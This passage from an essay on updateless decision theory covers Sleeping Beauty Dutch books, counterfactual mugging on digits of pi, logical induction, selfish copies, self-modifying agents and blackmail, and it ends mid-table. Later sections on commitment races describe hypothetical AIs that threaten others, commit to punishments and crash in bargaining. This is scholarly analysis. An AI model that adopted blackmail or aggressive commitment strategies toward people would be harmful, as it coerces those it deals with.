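This defence resembles the case for letting Clara keep her $100, but it is harder to accept here. Unlike Clara, Beauty doesn't know how the coin landed, and she would be better off refusing every bet whether it landed heads or tails.

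DiGiovanni also objects to choosing credences to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct would have to adjust her credence in heads according to her confidence in each theory, which is a strange basis for a belief about a coin. A reader replied by comparing the rules for credences and choices to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it second. A painter who follows both adds too much red. DiGiovanni rejected the comparison because a rule for credences and a rule for choices have different purposes. The reader is right that Beauty must drop one of the doublings to keep her $5, but DiGiovanni doesn't accept that keeping it is the test of what she should believe. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, likewise treats her credence as a separate question, about how someone who is bound to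 lose information should compensate for the loss.

Refusing to update can cost money too. In an example of DiGiovanni's, ten people close their eyes. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in red can take a deal that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose a man in red cares only about his own money and treats his evidence as just "somebody has a red jacket", which was certain all along. His credence in heads stays at 1/2, so he values the deal at $2. But at the start he had a 1 in 20 chance of winning $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting costs him 25 cents on average. If he had updated, his credence in heads would have been 1/11 and he would have refused. The same refusal to update would have led Miriam to the right answer about the charity.

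Conitzer's own Dutch book works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. This time Beauty wakes on both days and forgets Monday as usual. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can take a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 if it isn't. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $9 if it isn't. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 however the coins land.

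Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three sequences of rooms are possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each sequence a credence of 1/3. A causal theorist values the bet at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24, or −$2, and refuses it. An evidential theorist reasons that the colour of the walls doesn't affect her choice, so if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room. She values the bet at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24, or $4, and takes it.

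She could avoid this result by insisting that her choice in a white room tells her nothing about what she does in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, and he can add to the story a brain scan showing that the colour doesn't affect her decisions. Her mistake comes from ruling out the sequence black then grey when she sees white walls, because that is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. An agent that chose its policy by the prior would count all four sequences, value the bet at −$3 and refuse it.

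## A digit of pi and a copied person: how far back to go

In the cases so far, each problem included a prior. The experimenters told Beauty that their coin was fair, Clara's predictor said the same about its coin, and an agent choosing a policy could use those odds. In the next two cases, the agent must decide what its prior should contain. The first replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. In the second, the agent's values depend on which person it is.

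Nesov described the mathematical version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). The predictor tells Clara that it has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it were even.

Let e be the credence that Clara's prior gives to "even". A policy of paying is then worth

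$10,000 × (1 − e) − $100 × e

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If her prior leaves the digit open, e is 0.5 and paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If her prior includes the digits of pi, e is 1 and paying is worth −$100. Neither prior takes account of anything the predictor told her. They differ only in how much arithmetic they contain.

Strictly, an ordinary prior already contains this digit, because the rules of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them. Real reasoners fall far short of that. Uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces it with the question of what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is.

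*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, gives an argument for using the ignorant prior. An AI has to write a program that will face the predictor in its place, and the AI keeps whatever the program wins. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI has to decide whether the program should pay if the digit is even. That amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will write the program to pay. The program then pays despite having proved that the digit is even, which is by then as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI is going to do the later calculation itself, reflective consistency seems to require it to keep caring about a world it has proved impossible.

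Wei Dai asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the predictor used the parity of the 10,000th positive integer, or of 0. Nesov answered that the parity of a small number is connected to so much else a reasoner knows that it would be hard to imagine it being different, whereas a distant digit of pi is fairly isolated. A commenter on the later post answered more simply that nobody would have committed to pay on a fact as easy as 1 = 1, because they would have worked it out before committing. On this view, a prior should leave open only what was hard to calculate at the time, so how far back to go depends on how long the agent had been thinking.

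### If the digit had been odd

To decide whether Clara gets the $10,000 when the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what she would have done if it had been even. That is easy if she takes the predictor's word about the digit, since the predictor can simulate telling her "even" and see what she does. But if she checks the digit herself and makes no mistakes, she will find that it is odd. With a real coin, a causal model shows what would have happened if it had landed the other way. *Counterfactuals thick and thin* notes that nobody has anything like that for logical uncertainty.

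In Nesov's solution, the predictor finds the part of Clara's reasoning that calculates the digit, replaces its result with "even", and runs the rest unchanged. Wei Dai objected that the outcome depends on how the predictor makes this replacement, so there is no objective answer to what she would have done. If she knew the predictor's method and the prize was large enough, she would rewrite herself to suit that method. Wei Dai concluded that no decision procedure is reflectively consistent if it has to face every predictor of this sort.

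Wei Dai also noticed that the surgery gives Clara another reason to pay. When her calculation comes out "even", she can't tell whether the digit is even or she is the altered version inside the predictor's test. She might pay without having to care about impossible worlds, for much the same reason that a causal theorist takes one box because she may be a simulation.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records an attempt to define the prior directly. The attempt starts with theories that answer every mathematical question, including inconsistent theories. Each theory gets a "quality", the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and each statement gets the quality of the best theory that includes it. The difficulty comes at the next step, where the predictor has to evaluate "if the digit were different, the agent would pay".

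### Choosing early and thinking later

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces a fixed prior over mathematics with credences that improve over time. Its method resembles a market. Each mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price serves as the credence. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and the method sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A contract on "even" should trade at about 50 cents before anyone has calculated the digit, and close to $1 afterwards.

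As with Beauty, a Dutch book is a fair test of credences only if the bookie knows no more than the bettor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that when one has done more arithmetic than the other, it is no longer clear what the bettor "knows", so logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit her easily.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses an early stage of such a reasoner as the prior:

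1. Run the logical inductor for a short time and note its prices.
2. Use those prices to estimate the value of each policy. Here a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an act.
3. Select the policy with the highest estimate.
4. Run the inductor for the full time, give the policy the new prices, and do what it says.

If the first step is too short to calculate the digit, paying looks like a good bet when the agent selects its policy. The agent therefore pays, although it knows by the fourth step that the digit is even. It can still use what it has learned in the meantime for other purposes, because the policy takes the later prices as input.

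Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on when to stop the first step. If the step runs too long, the inductor works out the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it stops too soon, the early prices may be nonsense, since a logical inductor's first beliefs "can be almost anything", according to Demski and colleagues. Demski accepts that an agent that pays on facts that are easier to work out must also take crazier possibilities seriously. A commenter suggested using a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one, but then someone has to choose that earlier stage.

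For some problems, there may be no stage early enough. Suppose a designer will run an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which costs the agent something but is better for it than never existing. Planting is the better policy, and the agent will choose it if it hasn't yet worked out that it exists. But if the inductor starts with sense data or facts about the agent, it can infer the agent's existence from the beginning.

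Demski and colleagues want an agent with a terrible prior to behave as if it had updated wherever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. On that toss, it may have to pay $10 if the coin lands heads and could win $100 if it lands tails.

In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. The best policy is to estimate the coin's bias from those tosses and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. Paying after any particular set of tosses then improves the agent's chance of the prize whatever the tosses really were, so the best policy is always to pay. A policy chooser with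 the right prior therefore already uses the evidence when, and only when, the predictor does. Nobody yet knows how to give a logical inductor this property, partly because an agent that only thinks makes no observations in the usual sense, so it is unclear what its policy should respond to.

### Possibilities nobody had considered

A prior can also be bad because it leaves something out. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with a game of Chicken. Alice and another driver are heading towards each other. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and nothing if he swerves and she drives on. He can predict her perfectly and will swerve if he foresees that she won't, so her best policy is to drive on whatever he does. Then she sees that he isn't swerving, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve.

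A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its policy and crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what credence it should have given to reckless drivers at the start, if it had thought of them. If Alice settles on a credence of c, driving on has an expected value of −10c and swerving has a value of −1, so she swerves when c is above 1/10.

An ordinary updater who meant to drive on would infer that the other driver must be reckless, because anyone else would have swerved. Alice doesn't use that evidence, so she isn't updating in the ordinary way. If she decides that c should have been 1/20, she drives on and crashes, much as Leo takes the box with the bomb.

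Revising the prior can also leave an agent open to exploitation. A normal driver who foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers can make her think of them by refusing to swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy. They add that an open-minded agent might still choose to close its mind, for example if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict, or if it feared that it would later acquire beliefs it now rejects.

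Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose c. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between old credences. A detective who thought the butler twice as likely as the cook to be guilty should still think so after remembering that there was a gardener. But *Awareness revision and belief extension* reports counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. The standard arguments agree about how to respond to evidence, but Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) finds that they support several different rules for growing awareness, some too weak and others too strong. Schipper (2025) proposes a rule under which an agent with slight doubts about its prior may abandon it altogether.

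None of this changes Clara's answer about pi. She always knew the digit might be even or odd, so calculating it doesn't reveal a new possibility, and an open-minded Clara whose prior left the digit open still pays. Demski now uses the term more broadly, and his definition in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) covers any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

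### Paying every week

Demski argued for these wider changes in 2024 with a repeated version of the mugging. A week after Clara pays, the predictor comes back and asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and it will keep returning every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought her $10,000 in every week for which it predicted she would pay on tails.

The calculation is the same every week, so a policy chooser who pays once keeps paying. After two years she has given away $10,400. If the predictor used a digit of pi, she gave it away for the sake of a world she can prove impossible. Demski came to think this example persuades only people who already have doubts, and one reader calculated that a lifetime of payments was still a pretty good bet.

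His other example, Lizard World, is more damaging. Suppose Clara assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to being in a world where lizards pay $10 million to anyone who would refuse the predictor on Earth. A policy of refusing is then worth $10,000, and a policy of paying is worth about $4,945. She therefore refuses, and she will keep refusing however long she lives on Earth without seeing these lizards, because her prior never changes. An agent that updated would ignore the lizards once it was sure it was on Earth.

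An agent needs a broad prior to learn about worlds its designers didn't foresee, and a broad prior will include many such lizards. A reader suggested that worlds that reward refusal might cancel out worlds that punish it, as others had said about No-mega. Demski doubts they would cancel exactly. He expects that delusions would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own situation.

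Under one rule he considers, the agent chooses policies by its prior updated on the evidence it had at some earlier date, and that date moves forward without limit. Clara would pay the predictor for a while and then stop. But on the first day she would want to prevent herself from ever stopping, so the rule is not reflectively consistent.

Demski also sketches a bargain between the two branches. Suppose Clara has $500, the predictor will come five times, and she maximises the product of the amounts she would end up with on tails and on heads.

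| Times she pays | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would pay all five times and someone who had updated would never pay. One critic replied that such compromises don't make the basic choice any easier. For any single fact, an agent must give up either the benefit of knowing it or the benefit of ignoring it, and it can't tell in advance which facts are safe to learn.

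### A person about to be copied

The second case involves no uncertainty, and the problem comes from the agent's values. Wei Dai describes it in a reply under the post *Where do selfish values come from?* A machine is about to copy Victor, who is selfish. Afterwards, the Victor in the left-hand room will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the Victor in the right-hand room.

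Before the copying, Victor regards both men as his future self, so he wants the one on the left to give the other 2 units rather than keep 1. Once he is the man on the left, giving the units away brings him nothing, so he keeps the 1 unit. He knows all the facts at both times, but after the copying he no longer counts the other man as himself. If he could, he would make himself less selfish before the copying.

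A UDT agent can't be selfish in the way Victor is, for the same reason that it couldn't be selfish in the way the selfish Leo was. If the left-hand Victor keeps his unit, that history is worth 1 by his selfish standard and 0 by the right-hand Victor's, but UDT's utility function has to give both men the same answer. The function could count only pleasure in the left-hand room, but then the right-hand Victor would also act for the man on the left. UDT doesn't have to value copies equally, as Wei Dai has pointed out, but the weights must stay fixed whatever each copy observes.

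One reader of the post suggested that an agent can simply point to itself, much as a stored file position picks out data on the computer that holds it. The reader added that the same position picks out different data on another computer, just as Victor's "me" picks out a different person when his copy uses it.

Wei Dai lists three designs for a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on its own perceptions.
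- Its utility function is fixed from the start and contains a detailed description of the agent.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, and both refuse to pay Clara's predictor. People can't begin as the second, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. Wei Dai therefore thinks people are agents of the first or third design, or were until they changed themselves into the second.

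One option for someone of the third design who notices the problem is to *freeze* his values by adopting a fixed copy of what he cares about now, as an AI of this design would do. If Victor does this just before he is copied, he keeps caring about both men, and the left-hand Victor gives away the 2 units. If he waits until afterwards, he keeps the 1 unit permanently.

He can also decide that letting observations change his values was a mistake, and *rewind* them. How far he rewinds them affects what he chooses. If the left-hand Victor could instead give 3 units to a stranger, a Victor who had rewound his values to before his first observation would do that, because at that point he cared about everyone equally.

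Or he can keep both his values and his updating theory, perhaps because he values a way of deciding that is not too alien. Wei Dai concludes only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

### Caring about the actual world

Clara may have a similar reason for refusing to pay. She might agree that the coin was fair and that paying was the better policy, but care only about what happens in the actual world. "Actual" works like "me", because if the coin had landed heads, Clara would have called the heads world actual. A utility function that assigns one fixed value to each history can't represent her preference or Victor's.

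Caring about other worlds can also be a matter of degree. Wei Dai imagines that the predictor offers $101 instead of $10,000. Under the prior, paying still gains 50 cents on average. But if Clara gives the heads world 10 per cent less weight than her own, the $101 is worth only $90.90 to her, less than the $100 she would pay, so she refuses.

Demski has suggested treating this preference as *moral uncertainty*. Clara doesn't know which world's money matters to her until she sees how the coin lands. His *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a way to choose policies under this kind of uncertainty. In its main example, an AI will soon learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, which are equally likely beforehand. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, but filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

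| Policy | Each value counts only in its own world | Each value counts in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless AI does what one would hope. The last column supposes that people who value puppies also value them in the world where people value rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". They lead the AI to make rainbows everywhere, even after it has learned that people want puppies.

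Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses about values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Call that fallback policy π₀, and write Vᵢ(π) for the value of policy π if hypothesis i is true. The AI looks for the policy with the largest value of

Πᵢ [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π₀)]

where Πᵢ means "multiply over all hypotheses", and no hypothesis may do worse than under the fallback. With nosy neighbours, the fallback gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, and no other policy is better for both, so the AI makes what people turn out to value.

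The same method gives different answers in two of the earlier cases. If Clara divides her uncertainty into "money on heads matters" and "money on tails matters", paying in Nesov's game gains $10,000 under one hypothesis and loses $100 under the other. No deal benefits both, so she refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying on both heads and tails gains $9,900 under either hypothesis, compared with nothing if she updates and sees no link between her answers, so she pays.

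Demski admits that the method has faults. If two hypotheses about values are exact opposites, no policy can be better for both, so the product is always zero and the AI ignores improvements that would help every other hypothesis.

A commenter raised a more basic objection. If people don't mind which world gets its puppies or rainbows, they should prefer rainbows everywhere, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be a catastrophe if their true values favoured puppies, and that whichever values are their true ones, his method serves them better than ignoring them would. The commenter is right that rainbows everywhere has the higher average, at 100 units compared with 95 for Demski's policy. Demski accepts the lower average so that the outcome has some value under either hypothesis.

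### Whose prior?

Anyone who decides to stop updating has to choose which moment's prior to use. DiGiovanni and Wei Dai argued about this in 2024, in the comments under DiGiovanni's defence of updating. DiGiovanni thinks a person who stops should use the prior they have at that moment, because the point of not updating is to do better from then on. Wei Dai began by arguing that agents that can modify themselves will tend to become updateless and pass this on, so most of the decision-makers who ever exist may be updateless. It seemed odd to Wei Dai that hardly anyone would update if updating is correct. DiGiovanni didn't find this odd, because those agents were bound by their predecessors and DiGiovanni has no predecessor who did this.

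Wei Dai then imagined someone who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is right. She resolves that if she ever becomes convinced, she will adopt the prior she has today rather than the one she has by then. She could keep this resolution. But once convinced, she could also reason that at fifteen she would have made the same resolution about her prior at that age if she had known about updatelessness. She just happened not to have heard of it, and she can correct for that now by acting as though she had.

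The date of the prior Clara adopts affects what she does. Suppose she calculated the 10,000th digit of pi at twenty. She pays the predictor if she adopts the prior she had at fifteen, but refuses if she adopts the one she had at thirty. The same reasoning could lead her to use the prior she had at five, when she had no sensible credences about pi.

DiGiovanni answered that there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical earlier self, choosing between plans before knowing who she was, might regret that she later updated, but the person now deciding doesn't have that perspective. Wei Dai would find this obvious if people ran a decision theory with a definite algorithm and utility function, but people are guided by philosophical ideas instead, and Wei Dai doesn't know what philosophy will eventually say about which prior to adopt. DiGiovanni agreed that people don't run such an algorithm, but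 saw no conflict between that and updating. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that much power over them.

### Would an updateless agent keep its design?

The main argument for going back to an earlier prior was reflective consistency, but in 2024 Demski knew of no proof that updateless agents are reflectively consistent. Demski and colleagues gave proof sketches in 2025. They say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

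Their theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that under the agent's own prior, a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, because it includes from the start the acts that the rewriting would have forced. By fairness the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

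Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has settled every future act in one calculation doesn't have to trust its later self, and no real agent could do the calculation. They want a result for an agent that can't predict its later acts but has reason to trust them.

UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time, is a better candidate. But an agent using it can get stuck on "$10 either way" in the coin game and would then prefer to rewrite itself, so a proof has to exclude such cases. One theorem assumes that there are none. A more ambitious theorem covers an agent that reasons about its own procedure, and it needs five assumptions. One is that each rewrite changes only a single entry in the policy. The most demanding, *faith in joint argmax*, is that the agent knows how good its best later act will be, or overestimates it, without knowing which act that is.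 Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this assumption with a condition that the agent can check for itself.

All these theorems take the prior as given, and none covers an agent that is still learning mathematics. Fairness can also fail according to the agent's own beliefs, because a broad prior may include worlds that reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski had predicted that ignorance would probably lead an agent with such a prior to rewrite itself.

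A reader of Demski's 2024 argument doubts that agents using the evidential version of UDT will keep their updateless design, even with a sensible prior. Suppose a person today is deciding whether to build an AI that will cooperate with distant machines a thousand years from now. The AI may then treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar machines are cooperating. But the person's decision is evidence mainly about what other humans and evolved creatures do, so the AI would be relying on a connection that the person can't use when deciding today. The person therefore has a reason to build something other than an updateless AI.

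Demski answered that one can rule this out by assuming that an act and an earlier decision to enforce it are correlated with the same things. He sees this assumption as another form of fairness, because under it the world responds to what an agent does and not to how the agent came to do it. The reader agreed that the assumption would be enough but wouldn't rely on it in practice, since a human brain and a computer the size of Jupiter are unlikely to resemble the same other minds.

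## Blackmail: choosing policies against other agents

Clara and Nora face predictors that follow fixed rules, so each can look for her best policy without asking what policy would be best for the predictor. A blackmailer also tries to predict people, but he wants something from them and can choose his own policy.

Karl knows an embarrassing secret about Iris and can demand $100 to keep quiet. If he exposes her, she loses $500 and he loses $10 in expenses. Suppose for now that he always carries out his threats. Once he has made the demand, paying costs Iris $100 and refusing costs her $500, so she pays whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory.

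Now suppose that Karl predicts with accuracy r whether she would pay, and threatens her only if he expects her to. A policy of paying costs her $100 × r on average, and refusing costs her $500 × (1 − r). Refusing is better if r is above 5/6. At r = 0.99, paying costs $99 and refusing costs $5, because Karl rarely threatens someone who would refuse.

If Karl can't tell payers from refusers, Iris's policy has no effect on whether he threatens her, and she does better by paying. He gains $100 from each payer and loses $10 on each refuser, so threatening everyone is profitable as long as more than one person in 11 would pay.

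Iris's best policy also depends on the $10. If a newspaper would pay Karl $50 for the story, he would sell it whenever he expected her to refuse. Refusing would then cost her $500 no matter how well he predicted her choice, so her best policy would be to pay.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that a designer could protect an agent from blackmail by changing what it wants instead of how it decides. If the satisfaction of defying Karl is worth more than $400 to Iris, refusing is her best act even according to causal decision theory, and if Karl knows this, he leaves her alone. But spite can also help a blackmailer, because if the enjoyment of punishing a refuser is worth more than $10 to Karl, he has a reason to carry out his threat.

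### Subgame perfection

Without that enjoyment, it is unclear why Karl would expose anyone. Game theorists who require subgame perfection start from the last choice in a game and work backwards. If Iris has refused, exposing her costs Karl $10 and gains him nothing, so he keeps quiet. Iris can foresee this, so she refuses. Karl can foresee her refusal, so he has nothing to gain from threatening her.

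Suppose instead that Karl has already left a letter with a lawyer, who will post it on Friday unless Iris pays. Iris now has the last choice, and she pays. Subgame perfection rules out her refusing, just as it earlier ruled out Karl exposing her, because each would lose by carrying out such a plan. It allows Karl to use the lawyer because doing so changes which choices remain.

An agent that chooses its policy by the prior doesn't need a lawyer to hold it to that policy. If Iris is such an agent, she refuses even when Karl has threatened her by mistake and will expose her. If Karl is such an agent, he may pay $10 to expose a woman who has already refused, because a policy of exposing refusers looked profitable beforehand. The table shows what each gets if Karl predicts perfectly.

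| | Iris would pay | Iris would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Karl threatens only people who would pay | Karl +$100, Iris −$100 | Both $0 |
| Karl threatens everyone and exposes refusers | Karl +$100, Iris −$100 | Karl −$10, Iris −$500 |

If Karl threatens only payers, Iris should be a refuser. But if she knows that he threatens payers and refusers alike, she should pay. So each wants to fix a policy and have the other respond to it. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes this point about bargaining in general. Someone who won't let her policy depend on her opponent's can't be confident that he will let his depend on hers.

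### The race to commit

In Chicken, the driving game in which Alice met a reckless opponent, both players have the same options. Priya and Jonas can each dare (drive on) or swerve. The payoffs, listed with Priya's first, come from an example in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

| | Jonas dares | Jonas swerves |
|---|---|---|
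| Priya dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Priya swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Priya throws her steering wheel out of the window and Jonas sees it, he swerves, because 1 is better than −9, and she gets 5. Jonas could gain in the same way by throwing his out first. If they both do it at the same moment, they crash.

*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) discusses a rule that produces this crash without any steering wheels. Under the rule, each player chooses as if they were moving first and their opponent would see the move and make the best reply. Priya then expects 5 from daring and 1 from swerving, so she dares. Jonas reasons the same way, so he dares too and they crash.

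Gibbard rejects the rule and thinks it rests on confusing two claims. When Jonas knows how Priya reasons, she can accept that if she is going to dare, he expects it. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to dare, he *would* have expected it. Gibbard compares this to the case of someone good at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by ticking the correct total. This person can be sure that if she is going to tick $130, the total is $130, even though ticking $130 wouldn't make that the total.

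A follower of functional decision theory would answer that Jonas's forecast does depend on Priya's reasoning if he makes it by working through her reasoning. But two players can't always predict each other. In another of Gibbard's examples, two robots play a Ghanaian children's game in which one tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each can read the other's program, but they can't both work out the other's move in time, because then one would ensure a match and the other would prevent it.

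Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a wider danger. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. An agent can fall behind in this race just by thinking about what the others will do, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution hadn't been binding.

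Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of energy and the Nash AI can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI 37.5 and the other AI 62.5. If each demands what its own solution gives it, the demands add up to 112.5, and each regards the other as a bully.

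Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may lead even intelligent agents to commit before they have thought it through and foreseen this.

### Soto's argument

Since updateless agents don't need to make commitments in advance, some people have inferred that superintelligent AIs will avoid these conflicts by being updateless. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that this is unlikely.

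Soto considers a driver who watches her opponent and does the opposite. She never crashes into someone who has already made up his mind, but anyone who foresees her policy can make her swerve by daring. A driver who ignores her opponent's move can't be exploited in this way, but she crashes into anyone else who does the same.

With the payoffs above, the better policy depends on the prior. A driver is *responsive* if she swerves for anyone committed to daring, and we assume that two responsive drivers both swerve. Committing to dare gets 5 against a responsive driver and −9 against a committed one. Being responsive gets 3 against a responsive driver and 1 against a committed one. Committing is therefore better if the chance that the other driver is responsive is above 5/6.

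Suppose that chance is 90 per cent under Priya's prior. Committing is worth 3.6 to her and being responsive is worth 2.8, so she commits. If the chance is 70 per cent under Jonas's prior, committing is worth 0.8 to him and being responsive is worth 2.4, so he swerves and she gets 5. But if his prior is the same as hers, he commits too and they crash. Each has chosen the policy that was best by their own prior, and both can be perfectly updateless.

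A driver can't avoid this by gathering all the information first and then deciding how much of it to use. Soto points out that this decision would itself depend on the information, so an opponent could exploit it. If the decision doesn't depend on the information, the driver has made it from her prior.

DiGiovanni had reached a similar conclusion the year before. Updatelessness can get an agent out of a careless commitment, such as one made without thinking of some fair way to divide the gains. But if two updateless agents each avoid conditioning on the other's demand, they are playing Chicken again, and they may start from different priors.

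### Replies to Soto

Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents need not fear information, because they can learn anything and then react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can learn freely. The difficulty is deciding what their acts should depend on. Priya can watch Jonas's car as closely as she likes, but her policy must specify in advance whether she will swerve if he doesn't.

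One reader proposed that agents should ignore their observations when choosing a policy but update on their own calculations, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation. Even if there is one, an agent that adopts this rule may meet others that haven't.

Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by itself, since it helps agents find ways to exploit one another as well as ways to cooperate. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves.

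Yudkowsky suggests, more specifically, giving in often, but not quite often enough to make unfair demands profitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Someone who thinks $5 each is fair can accept a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six. The other person then gets just under $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. In Chicken, if Priya thinks 3 each is fair, she can swerve for a committed driver slightly less than six times in seven. He gets just under 3 on average. She gets about −0.4, compared with the −9 she would get by always daring. Against Karl, Iris could pay slightly less than one time in 11.

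This works well against opponents who know the policy and respond to it, but DiGiovanni objects that some won't respond. An opponent who committed himself because he expected most people to give in made a good bet by his prior, and it is too late for Priya's policy to influence him. Wei Dai doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answers for particular games into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky has agreed that this basic difficulty is unresolved.

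Kokotajlo regards the problem as a priority but is fairly optimistic. Real agents, whether people or AIs, will probably have developed defences against exploitation before they learn any game theory. The more of them resist, the less attractive an aggressive commitment becomes.

### Limiting the damage

Agents that can inspect one another's commitments can make their own commitments depend on what they see. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player commits to cooperating if the other has made a matching commitment, which makes cooperation stable. The players have to reveal their commitments, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni adds that such schemes work when both sides want the same alternative to conflict. The schemes don't settle whether Priya or Jonas should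 get the 5.

Another idea is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. Two drivers who had both thrown away their steering wheels would then have time to notice and fetch them. But each would prefer the other to do so first, so the waiting period could start a new race.

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes a game so that every player does better, however they would have played the original. It doesn't require deciding who should win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study how to achieve this with promises that others can check by watching the game, including promises not to take certain actions.

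Their 2026 paper adds payments between the players and applies the idea to the game of Chicken above. Jonas has a third option, to concede, which gives Priya 8 and him 0. He would never choose it on his own, because swerving is always better for him. Before the game, the two sign a binding contract under which each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and what they write determines what they must do.

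| Priya writes | Jonas writes | What the contract requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
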